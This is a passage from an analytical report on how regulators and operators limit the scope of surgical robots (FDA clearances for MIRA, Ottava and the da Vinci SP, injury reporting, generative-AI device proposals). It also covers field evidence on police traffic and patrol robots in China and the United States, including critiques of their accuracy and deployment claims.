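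### How the FDA limits a robot

The FDA divides medical devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines how a manufacturer applies to market a device. Most surgical robots are in Class II, for moderate risk. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a set of slides by an FDA official, lists the main routes to market.

| Route | Which devices use it | What the manufacturer must show |
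|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate-risk devices that resemble one already on sale | Substantial equivalence to the existing device, called the predicate |
| De Novo | Moderate-risk devices with no predicate | That general rules and a set of "special controls" give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | The safety and effectiveness of the device itself |

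A robot authorized through the De Novo route can become the predicate for later 510(k) applications, including one to expand the robot's own uses.

The FDA assesses a robot's intended use, such as helping a surgeon control instruments inside the abdomen, and its narrower indications for use, which name procedures and patients. A manufacturer can therefore add an operation to the indications without changing the intended use.

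### MIRA and Ottava

MIRA is a small two-armed robot that works inside the abdomen while a surgeon controls it from a console. Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System* reproduces the De Novo order of February 2024, which allowed the robot to be used only for mobilising the colon (freeing it from surrounding tissue) during keyhole surgery to remove part or all of the colon. The order limited use to adults at least 1.52 m tall and weighing at least 45.36 kg.

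The hospital has to apply these limits itself, because none of the order's 15 special controls requires the robot to check a patient's height or block an unlisted operation. Under the controls, the manufacturer may supply MIRA only to facilities that maintain a training programme and ensure that users complete it.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared MIRA for a second operation, removing the uterus for conditions other than cancer. The height and weight limits still apply, and for this operation the uterus must be no longer than 12 cm on a scan and the patient's body mass index below 40. The clearance also added suturing. MIRA previously had no needle driver, the tool that grips a suturing needle, and this helped keep the robot within its indications. Now only the indications and the hospital's own rules determine where a surgeon may suture with it.

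The new clearance relied partly on a study of 35 patients. Surgeons completed 34 of the operations without switching to another technique, which puts the 95% lower bound on the completion rate at about 87%. No patient had a serious complication related to the robot or the procedure, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. Nine patients had less serious complications, two of which the investigators attributed to the robot. Follow-up lasted at least 42 days.

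Johnson & Johnson's Ottava has robotic arms built into the operating table. On 21 July, the FDA (2026) issued a De Novo order that permits "upper abdominal general laparoscopic surgical procedures" in adults and leaves the list of operations to the manufacturer's instructions for use. Johnson & Johnson (2026) named ten in its announcement: gastric bypass; gastric sleeve; removal of the stomach, gallbladder, spleen, appendix or part of the small bowel; division of scar tissue; and two operations at the top of the stomach, fundoplication and hiatal hernia repair.

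A hospital needs that list because the phrase "upper abdominal" is too imprecise to enforce. The manufacturer includes appendix removal, although the appendix usually lies in the lower right of the abdomen. A scheduler who went by anatomy alone would turn down an operation that the company says is allowed.

The evidence covered fewer operations than the list. When Johnson & Johnson announced its application in January 2026, it said that data from a gastric bypass trial supported a request covering multiple procedures. Relying on that trial is defensible if the other operations require similar cutting, grasping and stitching, and gastric bypass is a demanding test of all three. But a surgeon removing a spleen faces different blood vessels and a different risk of bleeding. The FDA requires Ottava's label to state that the agency evaluated the robot as a surgical tool and did not evaluate how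 well the operations treat disease.

| | MIRA, February 2024 | MIRA, August 2026 | Ottava, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Mobilising the colon | Also removing the uterus for non-cancerous conditions | Upper abdominal procedures listed in the instructions |
| Patients | Adults of at least 1.52 m and 45.36 kg | The same, with limits on uterus size and body mass index for the new operation | Adults |
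| Suturing | No | Yes | Yes |

After authorising the two robots, the FDA required a further study of MIRA but not of Ottava, for which it decided that the existing trial data were sufficient. The MIRA study was intended partly to include groups of patients who had been scarce in the original trial, such as African American and Asian patients. The manufacturer had 48 months from approval of the study plan to enrol everyone, which puts the deadline in 2028 at the earliest. The FDA allowed a second operation before that enrolment deadline for the study of the first.

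These indications cover only part of what a hospital would put in a scope table. They specify the permitted actions and patients and restrict use to trained physicians in operating rooms. They do not limit how long a hospital keeps surgical video or who may watch it, although Johnson & Johnson sells Ottava with a connection to a digital system for surgical data.

### Forty-nine cleared robots

The FDA's databases also show how much autonomy the agency has accepted so far. Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records and identified 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. Fifteen had first reached the market before 2015 and were cleared again for wider capabilities.

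| Level on Lee and colleagues' scale | Robots | With clinical data |
|---|---|---|
| 1: the surgeon controls the robot continuously | 42 | 13 |
| 2: the robot carries out preset actions | 4 | 3 |
| 3: the robot also plans for the individual patient | 3 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | – |
| Total | 49 | 19 (39%) |

The level 3 robots milled bone, took prostate biopsies and harvested hair follicles. Manufacturers supplied clinical data for all three, compared with 31% of the level 1 robots. The groups are too small to show that manufacturers generally supply clinical data more often for more autonomous robots.

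The overall share is low partly because 44 of the 49 robots took the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer can often use laboratory tests to show that its device is equivalent to a predicate. Such tests may be enough for a new camera arm that works like the old one. They are weaker evidence for a robot that performs a new task, and 73% of the robots were designed for a variety of procedures.

One researcher screened all the records, so another might have classified some robots differently. The search also ended in December 2023, before the FDA authorised MIRA or Ottava. A surgeon controls the instruments of both, so adding them would not change the overall pattern. Shahid and colleagues did not recount the records in their 2026 review, but they also found that most cleared surgical robots only assist. Agler gives a more recent example of limited autonomy, the Maestro system, which recognises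 surgical instruments in the camera image and moves the camera to keep a chosen one in the centre.

### The dispute over level 4

*Surgery 4.0* places bone-milling robots and the lasers used in eye surgery at level 4, while Lee and colleagues found nothing at that level. They disagree mostly about which part of the work determines the level. *Surgery 4.0* emphasises that the machine, rather than the surgeon's hand, removes the tissue. A surgeon sets the laser's parameters and positions it on the eye, and the laser then cuts and reshapes the cornea in a programmed sequence.

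Lee and colleagues give more weight to who makes the plan. By their criteria, a laser that only carries out a surgeon's settings might be only level 2. They did not classify such lasers, because they reviewed only moderate-risk robots and the FDA treats the excimer lasers that reshape the cornea as high-risk devices. Their count therefore does not rule out level 4 machines in hospitals.

*Surgery 4.0* describes heart pacemakers as effectively level 5, since they sense, decide and act for years without a clinician. But pacemakers have a very narrow range of actions, so even a fully autonomous one has far less power over the patient than a robot that chooses which tissue to cut.

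The FDA has avoided this kind of grading. According to Lee and colleagues, the agency has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015 to emphasise that the surgeon stays in control. Agler's slides instead place devices on a spectrum from full human control to full autonomy, and include automatic insulin delivery and autonomous tasks in robotic surgery.

The choice of scale could have legal consequences. Lee and colleagues report speculation that regulators might require premarket approval for robots at levels 4 and 5. If they did, bone-milling robots already on sale might need it under one scale but not the other. A rule based on specific functions, such as choosing where to cut or continuing after an unexpected reading, would avoid the problem.

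### How a cleared robot gains new work

Intuitive Surgical has expanded the permitted uses of its da Vinci SP, a robot that operates through a single incision, by obtaining separate clearances for urology, throat surgery, chest surgery, colorectal surgery and the removal of growths through the anus. On 2 December 2025, the FDA (2025) added gallbladder removal, groin hernia repair and appendix removal. Thirteen days later, the FDA (2025) also cleared the robot for a form of mastectomy, the removal of breast tissue.

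Both December applications changed only the label. So did the earlier application for chest surgery, according to the summary that Innolitics reproduces. For the mastectomy application, the predicate was the same robot, already cleared for surgery through the anus, so Intuitive could reasonably rely on its earlier tests of sterilisation, software and electrical safety.

Predicate creep, as Lee and colleagues describe it, involves changes in technology. With the da Vinci SP, only the operations changed. Earlier tests can show that the arms still move accurately, but they provide little evidence on whether using them in a new part of the body helps the patient.

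Manufacturers can also change a robot between clearances. In its 2026 application for MIRA, Virtual Incision told the FDA about changes it had made since 2024 and judged too minor for a separate application. It had replaced some hardware and some materials that touch the patient, and updated the software to fix faults and improve functions. It assessed the hardware and materials for new risks and found none. The FDA requires the company to document such changes and list them in a yearly report, so in many cases the manufacturer is the first to judge whether a change matters.

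Public summaries may also leave out software that affects how a robot works. Lee and colleagues found two robots whose FDA documents mentioned machine learning features, and three more whose manufacturers advertised such features but whose public FDA summaries did not mention them. The study did not investigate why. The companies may have described the features in confidential parts of their applications, added them later, or used the term loosely in advertising. A hospital that buys such a robot should ask what the feature does and which version the FDA reviewed.

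Since the end of 2022, American law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and how it will control the risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

For example, the manufacturer of a robot that tracks instruments with a camera might plan to retrain it to recognise new scissors. The plan could require the new version to find the scissors in 99% of test images and to perform no worse with the old instruments. It would not allow the robot to start cutting tissue. A planned update is better than an unplanned one because the manufacturer must set the test before knowing the result. But the robot's behaviour can change without a new clearance letter, so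 a hospital also needs the manufacturer's update notices.

Companies often expect from the start that a robot's work will expand. When MIRA entered the market, Virtual Incision (2024) said that its first indication laid the foundation for other abdominal procedures. Johnson & Johnson is already running a trial of Ottava in groin hernia repair. This kind of expansion produces a dated public record, but when a surgeon gradually takes on new operations with the same robot, the only record may be in the hospital's own files.

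### Robotic mastectomy

A single breast operation can combine these ways of widening a robot's work. FDA's *Caution with Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Mastectomy* (2021) warned that nobody had established the safety or effectiveness of surgical robots for mastectomy or for preventing or treating breast cancer. The agency had cleared robots for other operations common in cancer patients, such as prostate removal, but after only about 30 days of follow-up and without evaluating whether the cancer returned or how long patients lived.

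The FDA had also heard allegations that researchers were studying robotic mastectomy without the required approval. It expected study sponsors to obtain that approval and to track cancer recurrence and survival. It only advised surgeons to get suitable training, discuss the alternatives with patients and report complications.

The December 2025 clearance of the da Vinci SP covers nipple-sparing mastectomy, in which the surgeon removes the breast tissue but keeps the nipple and skin. Before 15 December, a surgeon who used the robot for this operation in ordinary practice was working outside its indications. The clearance brought that use within the indications without any change to the machine or the operation.

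Intuitive's evidence included operations on a cadaver and a randomised trial that compared 26 patients who had robotic surgery with 27 who had open surgery. Surgeons finished every robotic operation without switching to the open technique. One patient in the robotic group had a serious complication, compared with six in the open-surgery group, but in a trial this small that difference could easily be due to chance. Robotic mastectomy took longer, averaging 128 minutes per breast compared with 85 for open surgery.

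In February 2026, Noorchashm, Paasche-Orlow and Simon (2026), in a *Citizen Petition* for a patient safety group, asked the FDA to withdraw the new indication until long-term cancer results were available. They pointed out that the FDA had granted the clearance while an FDA-approved trial of the robot for the same operation was still under way. They also said the FDA had removed its 2019 and 2021 warnings from its website in 2024 without explanation, and asked it to restore them.

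The main question is whether the FDA should judge the robot as a surgical tool or as part of a cancer treatment. If the robot removes the same tissue as open surgery, long-term results should be similar, and the trial gives this some support. Cancer cells were at or very near the edge of the removed tissue in 4 of 27 cancerous breasts after robotic surgery and 5 of 27 after open surgery. Noorchashm and colleagues reply that these short-term measures do not reliably predict recurrence or survival.

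A comparison of this size could not settle that question even with longer follow-up. Suppose cancer returns within five years in 5% of breasts after open surgery and 10% after robotic surgery. With 27 cancerous breasts in each group, researchers would expect one or two recurrences after open surgery and about three after robotic surgery, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

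### What a surgeon may do with a cleared robot

FDA clearance permits a manufacturer to market a device for stated uses, so it restricts manufacturers more than surgeons. American law generally lets doctors use a legally marketed device for other purposes, known as off-label use, if they judge that it suits the patient. Before the clearance, Intuitive could not have promoted the da Vinci SP for mastectomy, but a surgeon could have used it for that operation, subject to malpractice law and the hospital's rules.

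Off-label use can help a patient who has a rare condition that no company will ever study, or who is just below MIRA's height limit and has no better option. A ban on every off-label operation would harm some of these patients. But a hospital could let an exception for one patient become routine without collecting the evidence a manufacturer would have needed.

A hospital can restrict a robot's use more firmly than the FDA can. It decides which surgeons may use the robot and for which operations, and it can require a second opinion or an ethics review before off-label use. The FDA's training controls for MIRA and Ottava help indirectly, since a facility that abandons the training programme should lose its supply. But the training teaches surgeons to use the robot competently, and a well-trained surgeon can still use it for an operation that nobody has studied.

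This division of responsibility assumes that a person makes the medical decisions. Lee and colleagues describe a concern that robots at levels 4 and 5 might count as practising medicine, because they would make decisions independently. The FDA regulates devices, while American states license doctors and medical societies set many professional standards. All three would be responsible for a robot that diagnosed a patient and chose the operation.

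The law has not settled when a robot stops being a device and should be treated like a practitioner. A bone mill that follows a plan approved by the surgeon seems clearly to be a device. A robot such as SRT-H, which corrected its own movements on pig organs, makes more decisions but still works on an assigned step. The case for treating a robot like a practitioner would be stronger if the robot decided whether to remove an organ, or changed the operation after finding a tumour.

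*Surgery 4.0* cites a proposal to license autonomous clinical AI and reassess it continuously instead of approving it once as a device. This would suit a system that changes with experience. Someone would have to define the system's field of practice and suspend its licence if necessary, and licensing would not make either task easier.

Regulators can also keep such robots within device law and ask for more evidence. Agler warns manufacturers that adding autonomy to a Class II device may mean it needs premarket approval. Lee and colleagues expect premarket approval to increase confidence in safety, but warn that its cost could keep out smaller companies and slow progress in specialties with few patients.

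### Injury reports and what they leave out

After a robot goes on sale, the FDA learns about problems mostly from reports. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that may involve their devices, and hospitals have their own reporting duties. Surgeons and patients can report voluntarily.

The largest well-known study of these reports is *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), in which Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues analysed 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013. The reports described 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. In 8.6% of reports, an instrument operated unintentionally, the category closest to a robot leaving its task. In 14.7%, broken or burnt instrument pieces fell into the patient. A report does not prove that the robot caused the harm, since some patients would have died with any technique.

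The rate also depended on the operation. Heart, chest, head and neck surgery had about twice as many injuries, deaths and changes of technique per procedure as gynaecology and urology. Those operations are harder with or without a robot, so the comparison does not show how much the robot contributed to the difference. But because rates vary this much between specialties, a good record in one is weak evidence for adding another to the robot's approved uses.

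Nobody knows how many events go unreported. In *Underreporting of Robotic Surgery Complications* (2015), Cooper, Ibrahim and colleagues compared the FDA's database with news reports and court records and found eight cases that had been reported to the database late, inaccurately or not at all. Their search could find only complications that had appeared in the news or in court, so it does not give an overall rate of underreporting.

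The reports are even less useful for finding scope violations. An off-label operation that goes well produces no report. If it goes badly, the report may describe the injury without recording that the patient was too short or that the operation was not listed on the device's label. The reports also lack a reliable total of operations, so they can't be used to calculate how often injuries occur.

Suppose hospitals carry out 10,000 operations with a robot, and 500 of them are off-label. If the robot seriously injures 1 patient in 1,000 in its cleared operations and 1 in 200 in the others, the expected number of injuries is:

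9,500 × 1/1,000 + 500 × 1/200 = 9.5 + 2.5 = 12

The overall rate is 1.2 in 1,000, close to the rate for the cleared operations, even though off-label patients face five times the risk. Investigators could detect the difference only if hospitals recorded whether each operation, including those that went well, was within the cleared indications.

FDA orders require the manufacturers of MIRA and Ottava to supplement the ordinary reports with a yearly summary of complaints, adverse events, and any changes they made without a new application. Reviewers could use this summary to notice if complaints rise after an update. The FDA's 2021 warning also encouraged hospitals and manufacturers to set up registries. A registry that includes every patient would show how many were treated, a total that injury reports don't provide.

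### The FDA's proposals in 2026

Generative AI, which produces text, images or other output in response to open-ended requests, makes it harder to state what a device is for. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it. The paper covers medical devices in general, but several of its questions would apply to a surgical robot that ran on a robot foundation model.

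Medical devices that use generative AI can accept open-ended instructions, carry out several subtasks and give variable outputs. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that these features make a product's intended use harder to confine. A company could describe a robot as a suturing assistant, but that description would not stop its model from responding to a request to cut.

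The FDA suggests judging a device's risk by both its autonomy and the harm that a wrong output could cause. A single level of autonomy mixes the two together. A robot that only recommends where to cut might have less autonomy than one that moves a camera by itself, but much more potential for harm.

The agency also proposes a "competency assessment", loosely based on how physicians train and qualify. A device would first undergo benchmark tests outside the clinic, and its manufacturer would then confirm its performance in clinical use. The comparison with doctors is limited because a surgeon who passes an examination usually has related skills that the examination did not test, while a model may fail on a small variation of a task it has just completed.

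If a medical robot runs on a foundation model from a company outside medicine, that company may change the model without involving the robot's manufacturer, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported. The FDA has asked how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A manufacturer could avoid unexpected changes by keeping a fixed copy of the model in each robot, but it would then have to install security fixes itself.

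The FDA is also considering a voluntary file through which a model's developer could give the agency confidential information. Robot manufacturers could refer to the file in their applications, but it would not authorise the model for any medical use. Manufacturers would still have to show that their own robot was safe and effective.

A more controversial idea is for the FDA to accept greater uncertainty before a device is sold and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This could bring useful devices to patients sooner and uncover problems that trials miss. For surgical robots, monitoring would depend on a reporting system from which the FDA often cannot tell how many operations were performed or which uses were off-label. The FDA would need better data from hospitals before monitoring could make up for the weaker initial evidence.

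National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the FDA's paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The public comment period closed on 19 October.

In September the FDA issued draft guidance specifically for robotically assisted surgical devices. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, describes a 50-page document on what manufacturers should submit, including evidence on control delays, instrument movement, software, cybersecurity, clinical results and training. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI and surgical robots were among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

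Industry and patient groups asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance, align the draft with its other guidance and answer questions about animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. Cybersecurity affects scope because an intruder who can send commands to a robot can make it act outside its task. Simulation could reduce animal testing, but a manufacturer would first have to show that the simulated tissue bleeds, stretches and tears similarly enough to real tissue.

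The FDA scheduled a public workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026 on robots that act autonomously or that surgeons control from a distance. In its notice, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the agency invited manufacturers, clinicians and patients to discuss their experience and how to weigh benefits against risks.

Agler's slides from August list many of the risks of surgical robots. A robot may complete a wrong action before the surgeon can interrupt it, or fail to adapt to unusual anatomy. Surgeons may trust the robot when it is wrong, or lose track of what it is doing because they have less to do. The possible remedies she recommends include human factors tests and clinical studies.

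### European practice

In the European Union, the manufacturer states a device's "intended purpose", and for surgical robots an independent organisation called a notified body checks the evidence before sale. *Surgery 4.0* argues that the EU's medical device law assumes a device stays the same after certification, and so cannot govern software that keeps learning. This slightly overstates the problem, because manufacturers must already submit substantial changes to the notified body. A system that changes gradually is harder to regulate, because no single update is large enough to prompt a review.

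*Surgery 4.0* supports validating each procedure separately and monitoring systems continuously, with automatic suspension when performance falls below a threshold. A French working group developed the wider plan behind these ideas and was still surveying hospitals and manufacturers in 2026. Automatic suspension would catch gradual decline better than a yearly report, but the robot would need to finish or safely hand over any operation already under way.

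## Field evidence from road patrol robots

Police forces in the United States do not need anything like FDA clearance before they put a robot on patrol, so public information about these robots comes mostly from police announcements, company figures and news reports. These sources describe each robot's intended tasks fairly well, but contain much less about how often a robot, or an officer using one, went beyond them.

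### Expressways and city streets

In 2024 Beijing traffic police tested a suitcase-sized robot on the city's Airport Expressway. It moves along the highway barrier at 5 km/h, weighs about 20 kg and runs for five to eight hours on one charge, according to Shine's *Police robots target highway traffic violations in Beijing*. It films vehicles that park illegally or drive in the emergency lane and sends the images to the police as evidence. It can also warn drivers aloud about congestion, crashes, roadworks and bad weather.

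The barrier keeps the robot out of traffic without any software, but the robot's low speed limits how much it can observe. If it went back and forth along a 2 km stretch, it would pass the midpoint every 24 minutes, so it would have about a 42% chance of passing a car that stopped there for ten minutes. Beijing police said they would use the robots on more highways. To judge whether that is worthwhile, they would need to count the stopped cars the robot missed and the reports officers rejected.

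Hangzhou, in eastern China, put 15 robots on duty on its streets on 1 May 2026, around the West Lake scenic area and the main shopping districts, according to People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026). Each robot is 1.88 m tall, moves on four wheels and wears a police cap and a reflective vest. Its arms perform eight kinds of traffic gesture in time with the traffic lights, so drivers don't get conflicting instructions.

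SUPCON Information, a local company, makes the robots. Cao Hui, who heads its innovation centre for intelligent unmanned systems, told Reuters in August that they work from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. and move between preset positions at junctions without remote control. Police can monitor and dispatch them from a central platform. The robots have no power to arrest, according to the Reuters report in The Standard. People's Daily describes their monitoring as round-the-clock, which conflicts with Cao's hours. An outsider could not tell from the two accounts whether a robot that issued warnings at 9 p.m. was outside its scope.

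On 1 October 2025, the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office in Florida unveiled a self-driving patrol car called PUG, for "police unmanned ground" vehicle. The car is a converted Ford Explorer donated by the nonprofit Policing Lab. Cetoute (2025) reported in *Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office Unveils Nation's 1st Autonomous Cruiser* that it would mainly follow preset routes, with a deputy in the front seat for at least the first year. It would have a speed limit, stay off highways and turnpikes, and take no part in police chases.

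Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, are considering a similar plan, in which driverless cars would follow preset downtown routes and stream live video to the department's crime centre (Wardwell and Wilkinson, 2026, *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?*).

| Robot | Roads | Limits on movement | Role of police | What it may do to road users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing barrier robot (tested in 2024) | Expressway | Follows the barrier at 5 km/h | Receive its evidence | Film violations; give voice alerts |
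| Hangzhou traffic robots (since May 2026) | City junctions | Preset positions | Monitor and dispatch | Signal, warn and report repeated violations |
| Miami-Dade patrol car (unveiled October 2025) | Local streets, not highways | Mainly preset routes, at limited speed | Deputy at the wheel | Film and read number plates; no traffic stops or tickets |
| Raleigh patrol cars (proposed in October 2026) | Downtown streets | Preset routes | Watch live video | Film |

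Evidence from city junctions is a poor guide to expressways, and vice versa. A robot at a city junction meets slow traffic, pedestrians and people who want directions. On an expressway it meets few people on foot, but a car that hits it or swerves to avoid it will probably be travelling much faster.

### Counting warnings in Hangzhou

SUPCON told Reuters that its 15 robots in Hangzhou had issued more than 170,000 warnings since May. It said they had helped cut monthly cases of helmetless riding and of vehicles crossing stop lines by more than 40%. Hangzhou's traffic police did not answer a request for comment, and Reuters could not verify the figures.

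Earlier figures are inconsistent, which is why an outsider would want the underlying records. People's Daily reported that by late June the robots had worked 647.7 hours, issued more than 25,000 warnings and averaged one warning every 1 minute 43 seconds while on duty. The first two figures give an average of about one every 1 minute 33 seconds.

The number of hours is also puzzling. If 647.7 hours is the total for all 15 robots, each worked about 43 hours in eight weeks, or some 45 minutes a day, and issued warnings almost constantly during those short shifts. If each robot worked 647.7 hours, it worked about 11 hours a day, which matches the hours Cao gave, and issued a warning only about every 23 minutes.

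The robots issued about 440 warnings a day up to late June, then must have issued roughly 2,600 a day over the next eight weeks to reach 170,000. Violations could still have fallen if the robots worked longer hours or moved to busier junctions. SUPCON might also have made the software more sensitive or added new kinds of violation. The June account mentions helmets and stop lines, while the August account also lists e-bikes carrying passengers and pedestrians crossing against the lights. If an update added those, it widened the robots' task, and someone should have tested the new functions separately. Dated software versions and daily counts for each kind of violation would show whether an update contributed to the increase.

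SUPCON said in August that nearly 50 of its robots were working in about eight cities and that it expected almost 200 by the end of the year.

### Accuracy and wrongful warnings

SUPCON also claims that its robots recognise violations with more than 95% accuracy, but the share of their warnings that are right could be much lower. Suppose a robot correctly identifies 95% of riders without helmets and 95% of riders with them, and 50 in every 1,000 riders have no helmet. On average, it will correctly warn 47.5 of those 50 riders and wrongly warn 5% of the other 950, which is also 47.5, so half of its warnings will be wrong.

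If p is the proportion of riders without helmets, the share of warnings that are right is:

0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p))

| Riders without helmets, per 1,000 | Correct warnings | Wrong warnings | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 30 | 28.5 | 48.5 | 37% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

The share of warnings that go to actual offenders falls as more riders obey the law. If the robots did reduce helmetless riding by 40%, from 50 riders in 1,000 to 30, an even larger majority of their warnings would go to people who had done nothing wrong.

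By accuracy, SUPCON may instead have meant the share of warnings that officers later confirmed, in which case at most 5% of the 170,000 warnings, or 8,500, were wrong. Or it may have meant the share of all riders that the software classified correctly. That figure could be almost meaningless, because if 95% of riders wear helmets, a robot that never warned anybody would be 95% accurate. A police force should ask for both the share of violations that the robot detects and the share of its warnings that are correct, with separate figures for bad weather. Strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can affect the robots' cameras and radar, so the errors probably cluster at certain hours and junctions.

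A mistaken reminder does little harm if the rider can ignore it. But People's Daily reports that if a person does not correct the violation after three reminders, the system stores the evidence and sends it to a police early warning centre. Cao described the aim as replacing punishment with a timely reminder, though the robot also starts a process that could end in punishment for people who do not comply.

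This process may increase the share of mistakes among the cases that reach the police. A rider without a helmet can put one on or get off the bike, but a rider whose helmet the software fails to recognise has nothing to correct. In the example with 50 helmetless riders, suppose 80% of those correctly warned comply, leaving about 9.5. If the software repeats its error each time for all 47.5 riders it wrongly warned, only 9.5 of the 57 cases that reach the police, or 17%, will be genuine.

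The three reminders are usually not independent checks, because the rider, the helmet and the light are the same each time, so three mistakes in a row are more likely than the 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000, that independent checks would give. An officer should therefore examine the images before anyone receives a penalty, and the force should publish how many cases officers reject.

### What a fair comparison would need

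The claimed 40% fall in violations might have other causes. Police often introduce a new machine with publicity and extra patrols. Officers may also have placed the robots at junctions that had just had an unusually bad month, where violations would probably have fallen anyway.

Hangzhou was well placed to run a controlled comparison. Before deployment, the development team studied 28 representative junctions and collected more than 1,200 hours of traffic data. The city could have chosen 15 of these junctions at random for the robots and kept the other 13 as a comparison group. Fixed cameras, separate from the robots, would have recorded all 28 at the same hours before and after the robots arrived. People who did not know the purpose of the study would have counted both violations and total riders, because a wet week can reduce violations by keeping people at home.

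Suppose helmetless riding fell from 100 riders per 1,000 to 58 at the junctions with robots, and from 100 to 75 at the others. The robot junctions would show a 42% fall, but the rate there would probably have dropped to about 75 without the robots. The reduction due to the robots would be about 17 riders per 1,000, or 23% of the expected 75.

The study's sample would be 28 junctions, no matter how many riders passed through them, because riders at the same junction share its layout, weather and police presence. The counts should continue for several months, because any effect may fade once riders are used to seeing a 1.88 m robot in a police cap. They should also cover nearby streets, since riders without helmets might have moved there.

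Even a well-run comparison of this kind would not show that the city needs a robot, because a camera and loudspeaker on a pole might have the same effect without wheels that can fail or arms that can confuse drivers. The city could test this at a third group of junctions. It should also record near misses, because riders may brake suddenly when a robot speaks to them. In one exchange that People's Daily describes, the robot told a rider who had passed the stop line to reverse, which is safe only if nobody is close behind.

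### The Miami-Dade pilot

In October 2025, Policing Lab announced the launch of a 12-month pilot in Miami-Dade to evaluate response times, deterrence, officer safety and public trust. It said the results would help determine whether the programme expanded. The twelve months are over, but neither Policing Lab nor the sheriff's office appears to have published any results.

The pilot could hardly have measured most of those outcomes on its published timetable. In January 2026 the car was not yet active in the field and the pilot had no end date, according to WLRN's *Nation’s first autonomous police vehicle is getting ready for Miami-Dade service* (2026). That month, in Government Fleet's *PUG* (2026), Sean Malinowski of Policing Lab described a plan for six months at community events, followed by six months to a year of tests on a closed circuit with a safety driver. The car could gather opinions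 at community events, but it could not reduce emergency response times or deter burglars without patrolling.

Malinowski believes that a marked patrol presence can reduce crime by 20–30% where the car is assigned. One car would need a long trial to show this. If an area has ten burglaries a month and the car reduces them by 25%, the area would have about 45 burglaries over six months instead of 60. Even if the car had no effect, a difference that large between two six-month periods would arise by chance about one time in six. Policing Lab would need more cars, more areas or more time, along with similar areas that had no car.

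Descriptions of the car's limits also differ. Cetoute reported that it mainly follows preset routes, and Policing Lab's Anthony Grubisic told WLRN that a later version would keep to predetermined routes, specific speed limits and geofenced areas. But the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office newsletter *Looking Back, Moving Forward Together* (2025) describes software that adjusts patrol routes in real time according to crime trends, officers' requests and data from a control centre. These accounts could be compatible if the software only chooses among approved routes. If it can create new ones, where the car patrols on any night depends on crime data that nobody outside the department can inspect.

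It is also unclear how much the car drives itself. The newsletter rates it at Level 3 automation, which means the car drives itself in certain conditions and a person must be ready to take over. According to WLRN, full control of steering and braking would come only in a later phase. An evaluation of the pilot should record how many kilometres the software drove and how often the deputy took over, because a clean safety record is weak evidence that the software is safe if the deputy did most of the driving.

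The financial case creates pressure to remove the deputy. Policing Lab hopes for about 8,000 patrol hours a year, or nearly 22 hours a day, although Cetoute reported a maximum of 16. With a deputy always on board, 8,000 hours would require four deputies working 2,000 hours each. Malinowski estimates that the car could cost about a third as much as an officer in a vehicle, but most of that saving depends on the car driving alone. A sheriff who has already announced the savings may find it hard to keep a deputy in the car if the safety evidence is late or weak.

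### From traffic duty to surveillance

*Regulating Police Robots*, a 2023 legal study, discusses four police uses of robots: first response, use of force, law enforcement and proactive policing. It also notes that the robots vary widely in their cameras, sensors and software, such as facial recognition. If a robot already has the sensors, it can move from one of these uses to another without new hardware.

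The Miami-Dade car has many sensors for a vehicle whose stated job is to be visible. The sheriff's newsletter lists all-round cameras, number plate readers, a launch platform for a drone, and a station that can scan fingerprints and faces. Its listed uses include patrols of crime hot spots, security at large events, searches for missing people and counterterrorism. Malinowski also mentioned possible sensors for gunshots and for chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. With a list this long, an auditor would struggle to name police work outside the car's purpose.

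The published limits mostly restrict where and how the car drives. A number plate reader needs separate limits because it records the plate of every passing vehicle. If the car read 500 plates an hour for 8,000 hours a year, it would collect 4 million readings, few of them related to a crime. Policing Lab says that the system will store patrol routes, video and alerts from its software. The public would also need to know how long the records will be kept, who may search them, and whether police may use them for purposes unrelated to the patrol.

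Interest from other organisations could widen the task further. By January 2026 Policing Lab had received more than two dozen calls from potential users, including airports, other police forces and groups abroad. Malinowski said everyone had a different idea of how to use the car. Some of these ideas may be good, but the car had not patrolled any public streets by then, so Miami-Dade's experience would give an airport little basis for buying one.

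Police drone systems can expand quickly once they are in service. Cincinnati started with a few officers flying drones from a van. In July 2025 the city installed nine drones that could reach about 40% of its area, and by March 2026 it had 25 that could reach about 90%, according to Police1's *The hidden return on DFR*, an account of a conference session sponsored by the drone manufacturer Skydio. DFR stands for "drone as first responder", a programme in which a drone flies to an emergency call before officers arrive.

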